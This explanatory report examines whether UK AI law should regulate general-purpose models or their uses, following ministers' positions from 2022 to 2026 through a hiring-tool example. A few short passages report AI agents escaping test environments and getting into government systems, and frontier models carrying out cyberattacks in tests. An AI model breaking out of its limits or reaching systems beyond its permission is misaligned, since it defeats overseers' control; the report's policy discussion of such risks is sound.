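# Where UK oversight of AI should attach: to general-purpose models or to their uses

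## What it means to regulate AI at platform level or application level

The United Kingdom has no general law on artificial intelligence (AI). Older laws, on matters such as data protection and equality, apply to AI as they do to other technology, and government guidance covers some of the gaps. If Parliament were to create new legal duties, it would have to decide where to attach them. Regulation at platform level would place duties on the companies that develop general-purpose AI models, whatever anyone later does with those models. Regulation at application level would attach duties to particular uses of AI, such as hiring staff or diagnosing illness, and place them on the organisations that supply or use AI for those purposes. The UK has so far relied almost entirely on rules about uses. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy,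 describes a strategy of governing AI "at point of use" and notes that the UK, unlike the European Union, held back from regulating the development of the most capable models.

In "platform-level regulation", the platform is the general-purpose model together with its developer, because other businesses build products on the model, much as they might build on an operating system. In British politics, "platform" usually means a social media site or another service that carries what its users post, the kind of service that the Online Safety Act 2023 covers. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) use "online platforms" in that usual sense in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a legal study from Queen Mary University of London with funding from Microsoft.

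### Models with one task and models with many

Regulators face a choice between the two levels mainly because some AI systems can do many jobs. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by MPs and peers on the Joint Committee on Human Rights, distinguishes task-specific systems from those that run on a "foundation model", also called a "general-purpose model". A foundation model can perform many tasks, and companies can build it into many products. A company that trains a spam filter knows how customers will use it, so a rule about spam filters covers both development and use. But the company that trains a foundation model may not know what its customers' customers are using it for.

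A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the set changes as better ones appear. An open-weight model is one whose developer lets anyone download the trained parameters, which are the numbers that determine the model's behaviour. This matters for regulation because a developer that keeps the parameters private can correct or withdraw its model, but no one can recall the copies of an open-weight model. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's report on AI safety, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), describes open-weight models as easy to adopt and hard to control after release. It adds that firms headquartered in the United States and China develop most of the leading models of both kinds.

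### One hiring tool and the companies behind it

Suppose a developer in California trains a general-purpose language model. An American cloud company hosts it, running the model on its own machines and charging other businesses for access. A software firm in Leeds pays for that access and builds a hiring tool that scores job applications out of 100. A haulage company in Cardiff buys the tool, receives 600 applications for a planning job and interviews the twenty highest scorers. One applicant, who spent three of the past ten years at home with small children, scores 61 and gets a rejection by email. Supply chains like this one are ordinary.

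The developer knows the most about the model, including what went into the training data, how the model performed in the company's own tests and where it tends to fail. It also has the most control, since it can retrain the model, block certain kinds of request or delay the release. But it does not know that the hiring tool exists. Reed and colleagues make the same point about developers in general, who understand their models' limitations but do not know how other people will use the models.

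The developer often cannot find out by watching the traffic. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to other companies' models through a service called Bedrock. AWS's *Data protection*, part of the Bedrock documentation, explains that Amazon copies each developer's software into accounts the developer cannot enter, so the developer sees neither the customers' prompts nor the model's answers. However, AWS's *Data retention* lists a setting under which Amazon keeps customers' data and shares it with the developer, and customers must accept this setting to use certain models. Under another setting, Amazon stores nothing. A host of this kind knows who its customers are and can cut one off, but it does not retrain the model and may have no record of what the model wrote about the applicant in Cardiff.

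The software firm in Leeds wrote the instructions that tell the model what a good application looks like. It knows how its tool turns the model's answer into a score, and how the tool performed on any sample applications it tried. It can rewrite the instructions, hide names and dates from the model or switch to a different model. It cannot examine the training data, and it can only work around faults in the model. Reed and colleagues observe that firms in this position are often smaller and less technically capable than the model's developer, although they adapt the model to the setting where the harm occurs.

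The haulage company knows the job, who applied and who got an interview, so it is in the best position to notice that hardly any mothers are interviewed. It can lower the cut-off, ask a manager to read the rejected applications or stop using the tool. But it knows next to nothing about the model, possibly not even its name. The applicant knows that she did not get the job, but she may not know that a tool scored her application, and if she doesn't, she has little reason to question the score. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that people are often unaware that an organisation is using AI in a way that affects them.

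Several things could explain why she scored 61 and was rejected. The model may have learned from its training text to treat gaps in employment as a bad sign. The software firm may have told the model to prefer continuous experience. The employer may have set the pass mark so high that a small penalty was enough to rule her out. All three could easily be true at once, even if each company's contribution looked harmless when that company tested its own part. Reed and colleagues note that some risks come from the interaction of several companies' work and appear only in use, which is one reason an organisation at the end of a chain may not know the risks it is taking on. They also point out that companies keep what they know confidential, and that a company may not realise it has created a risk.

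This restricted view is called the "accountability horizon". *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a study of how AI companies depend on one another, takes the term from earlier work by Cobbe and colleagues and explains it as companies' limited view of the chain beyond their own contractual partners. The haulage company has a contract with the software firm but not with the developer, and has no obvious right to ask the developer anything.

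The names for these roles vary between sources, which causes confusion. The haulage company is the deployer, the organisation that uses the AI system. Reed and colleagues call such a company the "user" and keep "deployer" for a firm in the middle that adapts the model, like the one in Leeds. In the EU's AI Act, by contrast, the "deployer" is the organisation using the system and the "provider" is the developer.

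### Two duties and where they attach

A duty to test a model for dangerous capabilities before release is a platform-level duty. It would fall on the developer in California. Testers would ask the model for help with, say, breaking into a computer network or making a biological weapon, and would try to get around its refusals to learn what a determined person could extract from it. The results would not depend on whether anyone had used the model to build a hiring tool.

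A duty to check the hiring tool for discrimination would be an application-level duty, because it arises from the tool's use in hiring. It would fall on the software firm, the haulage company or both. A tester might submit pairs of applications that differ only in a name or a career break, compare the scores, and then look at how many men and women the employer interviewed. The same model inside a tool for summarising delivery contracts would need no such check. The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), the white paper behind the present non-statutory approach, uses a fictional company very like the one in Leeds, "Good AI Recruitment Limited", as an example. It suggests that regulators could help the company with joint guidance on detecting bias and on how applicants might contest a decision.

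Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has already carried out checks of roughly this kind. After auditing several makers of AI recruitment tools, the ICO (2024) reported that it had made almost 300 recommendations and that the companies had accepted all of them, at least in part. It also published questions for employers to ask a supplier before buying. According to ITPro's *AI recruitment tools are still a privacy nightmare*, the audits found that some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, the traits such as race and sex on which equality law forbids discrimination. But the companies had consented to the audits, which excluded generative AI, according to Inside Privacy's *ICO audit on AI recruitment tools*. The audits would therefore not have covered the tool from Leeds, which runs on a general-purpose language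 model.

Passing one of these checks is little evidence of passing the other. A model that gives no useful help with weapons may still score mothers lower as job applicants, and a fair hiring tool may run on a model that can write working cyberattacks. The same type of harm can be regulated at either level. If Parliament required developers to test every general-purpose model for bias against women, that would be a platform-level rule about discrimination. The levels also differ in how far a fault spreads. The UK government observed in the white paper that a defect in a foundation model could quickly affect every product that companies have adapted from it, whereas a mistake in the Leeds firm's instructions affects the firm's own customers.

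Lawmakers who choose the platform level must also decide whether a rule attaches to the model or to the company. If it attaches to the model, they need a way to specify which models it covers. A common proposal is to use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training. *From Turing to Tomorrow* offers several possible thresholds: more compute than any model released so far, a fixed figure of 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), or anything within a factor of ten of the largest model at the time. As models grow, the fixed figure would cover more of them, while the factor-of-ten threshold would rise with the largest model. For example, if the largest model had taken 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the factor-of-ten rule would cover models from 5 × 10²⁵ upwards.

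A rule that attaches to the company can also cover conduct not tied to any one released model. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists weak protection for whistleblowers and weak controls on internal deployment among the gaps in Britain's arrangements. Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model inside the company, before or without public release. A rule that applied only when a model went on sale would cover neither gap.

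### The British bodies

Most of the legal powers that touch AI in Britain belong to sector regulators, each responsible for one field or one kind of harm. The main ones are:

- the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law;
- the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), which enforces the Equality Act 2010, including its ban on discrimination in hiring;
- the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises the conduct of banks, insurers and other financial firms;
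- the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, including some software;
- Ofcom, the communications regulator, which enforces the Online Safety Act;
- the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces competition law.

Ofcom, the CMA, the ICO and the FCA have coordinated their work on digital matters since 2020 through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) says the regulators lack the power to test AI systems before release or to stop a release. This is true for general-purpose models but not in every field, since the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets up a certification scheme for self-driving vehicles, as Reed and colleagues mention.

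The AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. It is not a regulator and cannot compel a developer to hand over a model.

Select committees are groups of MPs, peers or both who examine the work of one government department or a subject that involves several. They take evidence and publish recommendations, which ministers answer but need not follow. They also write letters, such as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), in which the science committee asked the AI minister for an update after several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test in July 2026.

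Individual MPs or peers, rather than the government, introduce private members' bills, and few become law unless ministers support them. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, has introduced one on AI regulation. He also opened a short Lords debate on AI in June 2026, according to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament.

Responsibility for AI within the UK government moved in July 2026, when a new prime minister broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Much of the department's work on science and innovation went to an enlarged business ministry, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST). But the government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, assigns AI strategy and AISI to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, and online safety to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. The Minister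 for AI, Kanishka Narayan, holds a joint post in the Cabinet Office and BIST, and the Business Secretary, who heads BIST, also speaks publicly on whether Britain should legislate.

### Four positions

One position is that Britain should not pass a general AI law yet. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, reports the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, saying that dealing with AI risks is "not as easy" as passing a law. Another position is that the law should govern what people do with AI, building on the data protection, competition, equality and online safety rules that Narayan listed in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Ritchie and colleagues want a regulator to oversee the developers of the most advanced models, in addition to rules on use. The Joint Committee on Human Rights would put duties on every company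 in the AI supply chain, from those that train models to those that use the finished tools, depending on the company's role and the gravity of the risk.

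## The case for waiting, and what British governments have done since 2022

Five prime ministers have held office since July 2022, and none has introduced a general AI bill. Ministers of both parties have said that legislation would or might come later, so the official position has been to delay it rather than rule it out. The reasons for waiting have changed. In 2022 and 2023 ministers mainly wanted to spare businesses an early burden. By the end of 2023 they were arguing that nobody understood the most capable models well enough to write good rules for them, and in 2026 they have put more weight on how little one country can do alone.

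### The decision to regulate use

In July 2022 Boris Johnson's government published a policy paper, *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI*. Ministers proposed that existing regulators should deal with AI according to how people use it, with no separate rules for the technology itself. They reasoned that the same technique can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, and that a regulator who knows the setting is better placed to judge. The government recalled in its March 2023 white paper that the 2022 plan put only a "small coordination layer" above the regulators, and that many respondents wanted much more.

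OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, four months before the white paper appeared. Rishi Sunak's government still kept its focus on how AI is used. The science secretary, Michelle Donelan, pointed out in her foreword that a chatbot poses very different risks when it summarises a long article than when it gives medical advice. She also wrote that "rushing to legislate too early" would risk placing undue burdens on businesses.

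The white paper introduced five principles for regulators to apply, covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to contest a decision, but gave them no legal force. The government argued that "rigid and onerous" requirements could hold back innovation and slow its own response to later advances in the technology. The white paper therefore created no new legal duties at either the application or the platform level, though it is often read as choosing to regulate applications rather than platforms. After March 2023 the hiring tool from Leeds was subject to the same equality and data protection law as before, and regulators did not have to enforce the new principles.

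### Why the white paper left responsibility where it was

In the white paper's section on accountability, which begins at paragraph 80, the UK government wrote that legal responsibility should go to the companies best able to identify, assess and mitigate the risks. But AI supply chains are complex and opaque, so a law could easily pick the wrong company. The government warned that putting liability on a business that uses AI but does not develop it "could stifle AI adoption". It also warned that putting too much responsibility on the developers of foundation models, merely because other people could use those models in many different ways, "would hamper innovation".

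In the hiring example, the haulage company in Cardiff might not buy the tool if it had to pay for every fault in a model it had never seen. The developer in California might restrict its model or raise the price if it were held responsible for every product others built with it.

Existing legal categories also do not match the companies in an AI supply chain very well. Data protection law distinguishes between "controllers", which decide how and why to process personal data, and "processors", which handle the data on their behalf. Product safety law distinguishes between producers and distributors. The government said it was not yet clear how responsibility for following the five principles would fall on companies in the AI supply chain. It concluded that it was "too soon to make decisions about liability" and proposed no change. Instead, it would consult lawyers and technicians and watch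 for signs that existing law divided responsibility unfairly, in which case Parliament could amend an Act.

This reasoning is weak. Nobody would defend an "inappropriate" allocation of liability or "too much" responsibility, so objecting to them does not help anyone decide how much responsibility would be right. And if the government leaves the law alone, existing law still allocates liability. The UK government illustrated this eleven months later, in its response to the consultation on the white paper, using a fictional accountancy firm called Count Your Pennies Ltd. The firm buys a recruitment tool from a British supplier, which built it on a foundation model that a foreign company had trained on biased employment records. A rejected candidate brings a discrimination claim, and an investigation finds that the tool discriminates. The government explained that the law commonly puts liability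 on the last company in the chain, here the accountancy firm, and only in limited circumstances on the supplier above it. It added that this could undermine the adoption of AI. So by declining to intervene in 2023, ministers had kept one of the two misallocations they had warned against.

The UK government's case for waiting to regulate foundation models rested more on how little was known about them than on cost. Researchers had not agreed on how the models worked, what they could do or what risks they posed. The government hoped that technical standards and "assurance techniques", such as audits, impact assessments and performance tests, would help businesses that built products on the models to manage the risks. It also promised to pilot a sandbox, a scheme in which regulators help companies bring new products to market.

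Ministers acknowledged that large language models were unlikely to fall directly within the remit of any single regulator. Yet they judged specific action on foundation models to be "premature", because it might stifle innovation, prevent adoption and distort the British AI industry. The only statutory measure they suggested was a requirement to report models over a certain size, judged by training compute, which is easier to measure than data or talent. They also warned that compute would become a less useful guide to who had powerful models if more developers released theirs openly.

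### The duty on regulators that never arrived

The government introduced the five principles as voluntary for regulators, but said in the white paper that it expected to create a statutory duty to have "due regard" to them after an initial period and when Parliament had time. A regulator under such a duty must take the principles into account when making decisions, but may give other considerations more weight. The government also said that it would not introduce the duty if monitoring showed that the principles worked without one.

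The UK government reported in February 2024 that its consultation had drawn 409 written responses and that most of those who answered the question on the duty supported it, but it postponed the duty. Data Protection Report's *UK Government’s response to AI White Paper consultation* (2024) summarises the position as no new statutory obligations "for now", with the duty still expected after a review of the non-statutory period. Meanwhile, ministers set aside £10 million to improve regulators' skills and asked key regulators to publish their plans for AI by the end of April 2024.

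The Conservatives lost the general election that July without having introduced the duty, and Labour has not introduced it since. Labour's Regulators (Growth Objective) Bill has a different purpose. It would let regulators run more sandboxes, and a business minister, Blair McDougall, told MPs in July 2026 that he expected regulators to use it heavily for AI (Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026).

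### The exception for highly capable models

Sunak gave a different reason for delay in a speech on 26 October 2023, a week before he hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. He said Britain would not "rush to regulate" and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. He proposed building expertise inside government first, in what is now AISI.

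The same government's response of February 2024 still recommended waiting, but it also contained much of the case for platform-level regulation. The government continued to think it more effective to regulate the use of the large majority of AI systems, but made an exception for "highly capable general-purpose AI", which roughly means frontier models. Bias in one such model could lead to discrimination in both healthcare and recruitment, yet no regulator had a remit covering the model as a whole. The Information Commissioner's Office, the Competition and Markets Authority and the medicines regulator could each act against developers within their own fields, but many regulators could struggle to enforce existing rules against the companies that design and train the models. Regulators therefore tended to apply those rules to deployers, who might not be well placed to identify or fix the problem.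 The government wrote that developers of the most capable systems had "the least clear legal responsibilities" while their systems presented some of the greatest potential risks.

For the time being, the government relied on voluntary action. Before the summit, Donelan wrote to seven frontier AI companies asking them to publish their safety policies, and all seven did. Ministers also published a guide to nine safety practices, including protecting a model's parameters from theft and giving outsiders a way to report flaws. At the summit, governments and leading companies agreed that both had a role in testing new models before and after release.

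However, ministers did not expect voluntary action to be enough for long. Companies were competing intensely to release more capable systems, and commercial incentives might not always match the public good. If more companies learned to build such systems, voluntary arrangements would become much harder to run. The government expected every country eventually to want binding rules on how developers design, develop and deploy these models. It sketched possible British rules, which would apply only to the few developers of the most powerful models. The government would use both training compute and capability tests to decide which models were covered, and would adjust the thresholds as the technology advanced. Developers might have to disclose information about their training data, manage risks in a prescribed way, meet corporate governance standards and act against misuse or unfair bias.

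Several questions remained unresolved, including when a developer should have to pause its work, whether certain capabilities should trigger limits on open release, and whether cloud hosts and data suppliers needed their own duties. The government valued what openness had done for innovation and scientific progress, but it also saw growing agreement on the need to explore testing the most powerful models before release, including those that developers meant to release openly.

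It would consider legislating only if it concluded that:

- existing measures were no longer adequate;
- it had identified interventions that would reduce the risks in a targeted way;
- it could not be sufficiently confident that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively;
- existing legal powers could not deal with the risks;
- binding rules would significantly reduce risk without unduly dampening innovation and competition.

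These conditions must all be met, and ministers judge whether each one has been. The response set no measure or date for any of them. For instance, it did not specify how many companies would have to break a voluntary commitment before ministers lost confidence in the rest.

There was soon some evidence on one condition. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that, before the 2024 election, the House of Commons science committee found that AISI had been unable to access some developers' models for testing before release, contrary to what the companies had agreed at Bletchley. That looks very much like a failure by some of the relevant companies to carry out a voluntary measure. Access has since improved. Narayan, the AI minister, told the Business and Trade Committee in July 2026 that AISI had evaluated all the recent core frontier models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. But the condition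 covered all relevant parties, and other companies also develop very capable models.

The government had promised to publish an update on duties for developers by the end of 2024. By then it was out of office.

### Labour's pledge

Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised binding regulation of the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. This was a firmer pledge of platform-level regulation than the Conservatives had made. The new Labour government weakened it almost at once. In the King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out the government's plans for legislation, ministers promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of those models. The accompanying list of bills did not include one on AI.

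In January 2025, launching a plan to spread the use of AI through the economy, Keir Starmer said that Britain would test AI long before regulating it, so that any rules would be proportionate and grounded in science. Labour had assumed in its manifesto that the government already knew enough to legislate for a few companies. Putting testing first brought the party close to Sunak's position of fifteen months earlier.

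Ministers kept the plan for a bill at first. *Fake bridge, real consequences*, a commentary by the communications consultancy SEC Newgate, describes them holding back AI regulation in favour of a "comprehensive" bill that might not appear until mid-2026. By then, more than 100 MPs and peers had joined calls for urgent regulation of frontier AI. The Guardian reported on 18 September 2026 that Starmer's ministers had also explored a law requiring testing before release, but that the government later dropped the idea.

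Both governments did legislate, or propose to, where they could point to a particular harm. Narayan gave examples in his February 2026 evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, published as *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). Ministers had decided that developers should face specific criminal liability over models able to create child sexual abuse material. They had also noticed that some chatbots might fall outside the Online Safety Act, and were asking Parliament for powers to bring them in. The liability for abuse material applies to developers and is in that sense a platform-level rule, but it concerns one capability with an obvious victim. Ministers have put off the more general question of what a developer must do before releasing a model whose harms nobody can list in advance.

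### Burnham's government and the Manchester Compact

When Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, he broke up the science department, which had written the white paper and the consultation response, and gave Narayan a seat at the cabinet table. These changes raised AI's status in government but did not bring a bill any closer.

At Labour's party conference that autumn, Narayan said that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, meaning AI that might surpass human beings and escape their control. He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. When Breese (2026) put this claim to lawyers for *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, John Buyers of the law firm CMS said that the minister was "overstating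 the position". A developer that trains a model in Britain on unlicensed material may face a civil claim from the material's owners, but is unlikely to be committing a crime.

Even if Narayan were right about copyright, his argument would cover only models trained in Britain. He had told the Business and Trade Committee in July that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI neither train their models there nor are incorporated there. A ban on training frontier models in Britain would not affect the frontier models that people in Britain use.

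A more careful statement followed on 12 October in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech at Imperial College London. Narayan (2026) said "We will legislate wherever necessary," but also that no country could meet these challenges alone. Burnham had already chosen an international route. In September, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Burnham would use Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to broker a global agreement. He presented Britain as an honest broker between other countries.

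The proposal acquired a name on 30 November, when Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out the "Manchester Compact" that he hopes the G20 will agree in 2027. It would have four "guardrails":

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in;
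- developers are open with governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks;
- the public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham said that AI might be approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which it could improve itself without human direction. He announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair, and asked companies to be transparent and to work with AISI. His office's announcement does not specify a legal form for the compact or propose a British law to match it. Yet the guardrails on incident reporting and independent checks cover matters that the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had listed as gaps in British law twelve days earlier, so Burnham is asking other countries to agree to protections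 that Britain has not yet enacted.

A week later the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law that would require independent testing of advanced models. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), he warned that Britain could lose access to foreign technology if it acted alone.

### What can be said for waiting

Britain's own record is the best evidence that AI rules date quickly. In March 2023 ministers thought that existing regulators could cope with large language models while the government monitored developments. By February 2024 they had concluded that this arrangement might miss significant risks. An Act drafted on the earlier view would have needed amending within a year, and amending an Act takes far longer than reissuing guidance. The systems causing concern have also changed. The white paper's examples were chatbots that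 write, summarise and give advice, but the incidents that troubled the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee in November 2026 involved AI agents that broke out of test environments and got into government systems. Legal definitions fixed in 2023 might well have covered the wrong thing.

Policy abroad was no more stable. In February 2024 the UK government cited the United States as a country already exploring mandatory rules. President Biden had ordered developers there to report on their most powerful systems, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

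It is also unclear what a law should require. AISI has told the government that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If that is right, a developer cannot show that its next model will be safe. Requiring such proof would amount to a ban, while accepting the best tests available might lead the public to trust a certificate that meant little. The UK government had already said in 2024 that AISI would not try to declare any system "safe" because the available techniques might not justify it.

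This is a good objection to a safety licence, but a much weaker one to a duty to report incidents or to let AISI examine a model, since neither duty depends on anyone knowing how to make the model safe.

Narayan mainly argues that expertise has achieved what a statute was supposed to achieve. He told the Business and Trade Committee that Britain was the only country outside the United States able to evaluate proprietary models from the three leading American developers before release. As far as he knew, no country outside the United States had obtained this access by law. In his view, companies cooperate because AISI's staff are good at finding faults. He did not rule out a statutory footing "at some point", but he wanted anyone proposing it to explain what it would add to an arrangement that already worked.

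In his October speech, Narayan drew on the history of the factory inspectorate. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in mills, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. The state appointed no inspectors until 1833, when it appointed four for thousands of mills. Narayan concluded, correctly, that a government needs expert institutions as well as laws. However, an Act of Parliament created those inspectors and gave them the power to enter a mill without the owner's consent. AISI has the expertise but no right of entry, so the history fits a proposal to legislate for AISI at least as well as it fits the present arrangement.

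An international agreement could cover far more of the industry than a British law. The United States and China, home to most of the leading developers, both belong to the G20, though they would have to keep to what was agreed. An agreement would also deal better with open-weight models, which Narayan said make it impossible for any country to be "an isolated island". But such agreements are slow. In September 2024 Britain signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which Narayan called the first legally binding international agreement on the subject. When the Joint Committee on Human Rights asked him about it almost eighteen months later, Britain had not ratified it, and a member of the committee said that no other signatory had either. Narayan said he saw no significant obstacles, but that there was a great deal of work to do.

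An international agreement would not remove the need for domestic law either. If the G20 decided that independent experts must be able to check developers' work, Britain would still have to give somebody the legal power to check it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee supports a global convention and has asked for evidence on how Britain might secure one in 2027, but it recommends domestic legislation alongside the negotiations.

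### What delay costs

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks, replied to the February 2024 response in the week it came out. Whittlestone, Shaffer Shane and Robinson agreed with much of it in *The UK is heading in the right direction on AI regulation*. Whittlestone was then spending a day a week advising the science department on AI policy. They thought sector regulators should handle most uses of AI and welcomed the admission that frontier models would need legislation, but they criticised the government's pace.

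They identified several drawbacks of moving slowly. Existing harms would continue while new ones emerged, other countries would increasingly set the terms of regulation, and British businesses would suffer from not knowing what rules to expect. They did not quantify these drawbacks, so their account does not show that delay would do more harm than a premature law. But the UK government supported the point about business in its white paper. It reported industry's complaint that the lack of AI rules across sectors created uncertainty, and said that this could undermine confidence and stifle innovation. Ministers had given the risk of stifling innovation as their main reason not to legislate.

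The think tank's most persuasive argument is about timing. The government wanted to answer a long list of questions before it legislated, but Whittlestone and colleagues replied that most of them "will never be answered fully". Legislation would probably take several years even if work started immediately, and ministers and officials would have to settle some of the details during drafting anyway. If a government waits until it understands the risks before it starts drafting, it adds the two periods together when they could have overlapped. Had ministers started in February 2024, a law might be coming into force about now. On the same estimate, a bill begun in December 2026 would take effect towards the end of the decade.

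The paper also found the conditions for legislating too broad to give the government a clear target. It called for more specific conditions with deadlines, and in particular for an explanation of how ministers would decide whether companies were keeping their voluntary commitments. If such a test had existed, the science committee's finding about access to models would have had a definite consequence.

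Their other proposal was to legislate first for what was already clear and leave harder matters, such as the treatment of open release, until later. Developers would have to report training runs above a certain size, give regular updates on their risk assessments and let AISI examine their models. These rules would answer much of the argument that there is too little evidence to regulate, because they would produce evidence. A government that wants to learn about frontier models before regulating them has a reason to stop developers from withholding that information. Those making the proposal accepted that requirements on frontier developers might raise barriers to new competitors and strengthen the largest companies, and they offered no simple solution.

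They also feared that voluntary agreements would break down over time, or would leave the government too deferential to the companies it was meant to challenge. Narayan's own evidence to the Business and Trade Committee partly supports this worry. He called Britain's ability to examine models "very tenuous" and gave this as a reason not to disturb the arrangement. It could equally be a reason to secure that ability by law while relations with the companies are still good.

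Waiting is easier to defend if the government uses the time to learn, and its record on this is mixed. Ministers have learned a great deal from AISI about what frontier models can do, but they seem to have learned much less about whether existing law deals with the harms. The 2023 white paper made a decision on liability depend on this kind of evidence and promised central monitoring of the whole framework. That same year, MPs on the science committee asked for a review of the gaps in AI regulation. In February 2026 the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, asked whether anyone had completed such a review. Narayan, the minister responsible, said that he had "not seen a single look that says, 'Where are the gaps on AI?'" He told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that ministers worked from particular harms instead and that most regulatory regimes had their own reviews, but he could not say whether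 regulators outside his department had looked for gaps.

Waiting matters more when Britain cannot repair the harm that occurs in the meantime. If the hiring tool from Leeds treats mothers unfairly, the firm can correct it and a tribunal can compensate the applicants, so spending an extra year drafting a better rule does real but limited harm. But if an open-weight model helps people make biological weapons, nobody can recall the copies. Narayan told MPs that he considered existential harm from AI a "pretty low-probability scenario" but took it seriously because the impact would be so high. For such risks, the evidence that would justify a law may emerge only after the release that the law should have prevented.

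## The case for regulating how AI is used

Some opponents of a general AI law only want to postpone it. Others would oppose duties on general-purpose models whatever the government learned by waiting, because they think the danger depends on how people use a model. They argue that the regulators who already supervise banks and medical devices can judge that danger better than a new AI regulator could, and that existing law already forbids most of the harm.

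### The same model in different settings

Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who co-founded the research team Google Brain, argued in 2024 that safety is a property of applications and that the law should deal with those. He was writing in his newsletter, *The Batch*, against a Californian bill on frontier models. He compared AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. The motor's maker cannot guarantee that nobody will build the bomb. If the law held motor makers liable for every harmful use, he wrote, they would have to stop making motors or make them too feeble to be useful. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the bill that September, partly because its requirements applied whether or not anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting.

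The UK government had reasoned in much the same way in its 2023 white paper, and applied the point within single industries too. Ministers declined to classify all AI in critical infrastructure as high risk, since some of it only looks for superficial scratches on machinery. They also did not want a chatbot that sorts queries for an online clothes shop to face the same rules as a similar chatbot used in medical diagnosis. They considered the opportunities missed by not using AI as well, because regulators had told them that a risk assessment should include these. A medical regulator can compare a diagnostic tool's mistakes with those doctors make without it. It is hard to see how anyone could make that comparison for a general-purpose model before knowing what it will be used for.

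UK Finance's *AI Whitepaper* (2023), a consultation response from the trade body for more than 300 financial firms, argues on more practical grounds that a generative model can end up in many products with different risks, so its developer may struggle to build in safeguards that suit them all. A bank that uses the model for lending knows who its customers are and how a bad decision would harm them. It is also already responsible for any unfair bias and must be able to answer its regulator's questions. UK Finance has an interest in this argument, since its members are heavily regulated and did not want more regulation. But it also accepted that they should carry most of the responsibility, which makes the argument more credible than it would be from a developer.

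Ng's comparison is less convincing for some frontier models. A motor supplies only rotation, and anyone who uses one to build a bomb has to know about bombs. A model that can find and exploit flaws in software also supplies much of the expertise. In addition, no sector regulator supervises criminals. UK Finance acknowledged this problem when it wrote that generative AI available to the public deserved "accelerated and focused attention", because criminals could use it for fraud and a developer might not know what each consumer was using it for. Regulating uses works best when a supervised organisation, such as a bank or a hospital, stands between the model and the person it affects.

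In February 2024, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee made a related complaint about the government's priorities in *Large language models and generative AI*. The committee thought the government had taken too narrow a view of AI safety. It considered fears about human extinction exaggerated, and judged a catastrophe, such as one killing more than 1,000 people in the UK, unlikely within three years. It wanted ministers to pay more attention to immediate risks and to the economic opportunity, and to give sector regulators better tools. However, it also called for mandatory safety tests on high-risk, high-impact models and thought it naive to rely on voluntary commitments, so its report does not support the view that regulating uses is enough.

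The committee's confidence about timing now seems less justified. Bailey (2026), the governor of the Bank of England, told the Treasury Committee in July that progress in some areas had exceeded experts' expectations. He said frontier models had planned and carried out cyberattacks in test environments without human help. He added that this did not prove a model could reliably attack a well-defended target, but he expected open-weight models to acquire the same abilities in time.

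### Five principles and the regulators who apply them

The white paper's framework depends on five principles, which regulators interpret for their own fields:

- **Safety, security and robustness.** Organisations should identify and manage risks throughout a system's life, and regulators may need to require regular testing.
- **Transparency and explainability.** People should be able to find out when and why an organisation is using AI, in as much detail as the risk justifies.
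- **Fairness.** A system should not discriminate unfairly, undermine anyone's legal rights or distort a market.
- **Accountability and governance.** Someone identifiable should be responsible for the system at each stage, and should keep the records to prove it.
- **Contestability and redress.** People should be able to challenge a decision that harms them.

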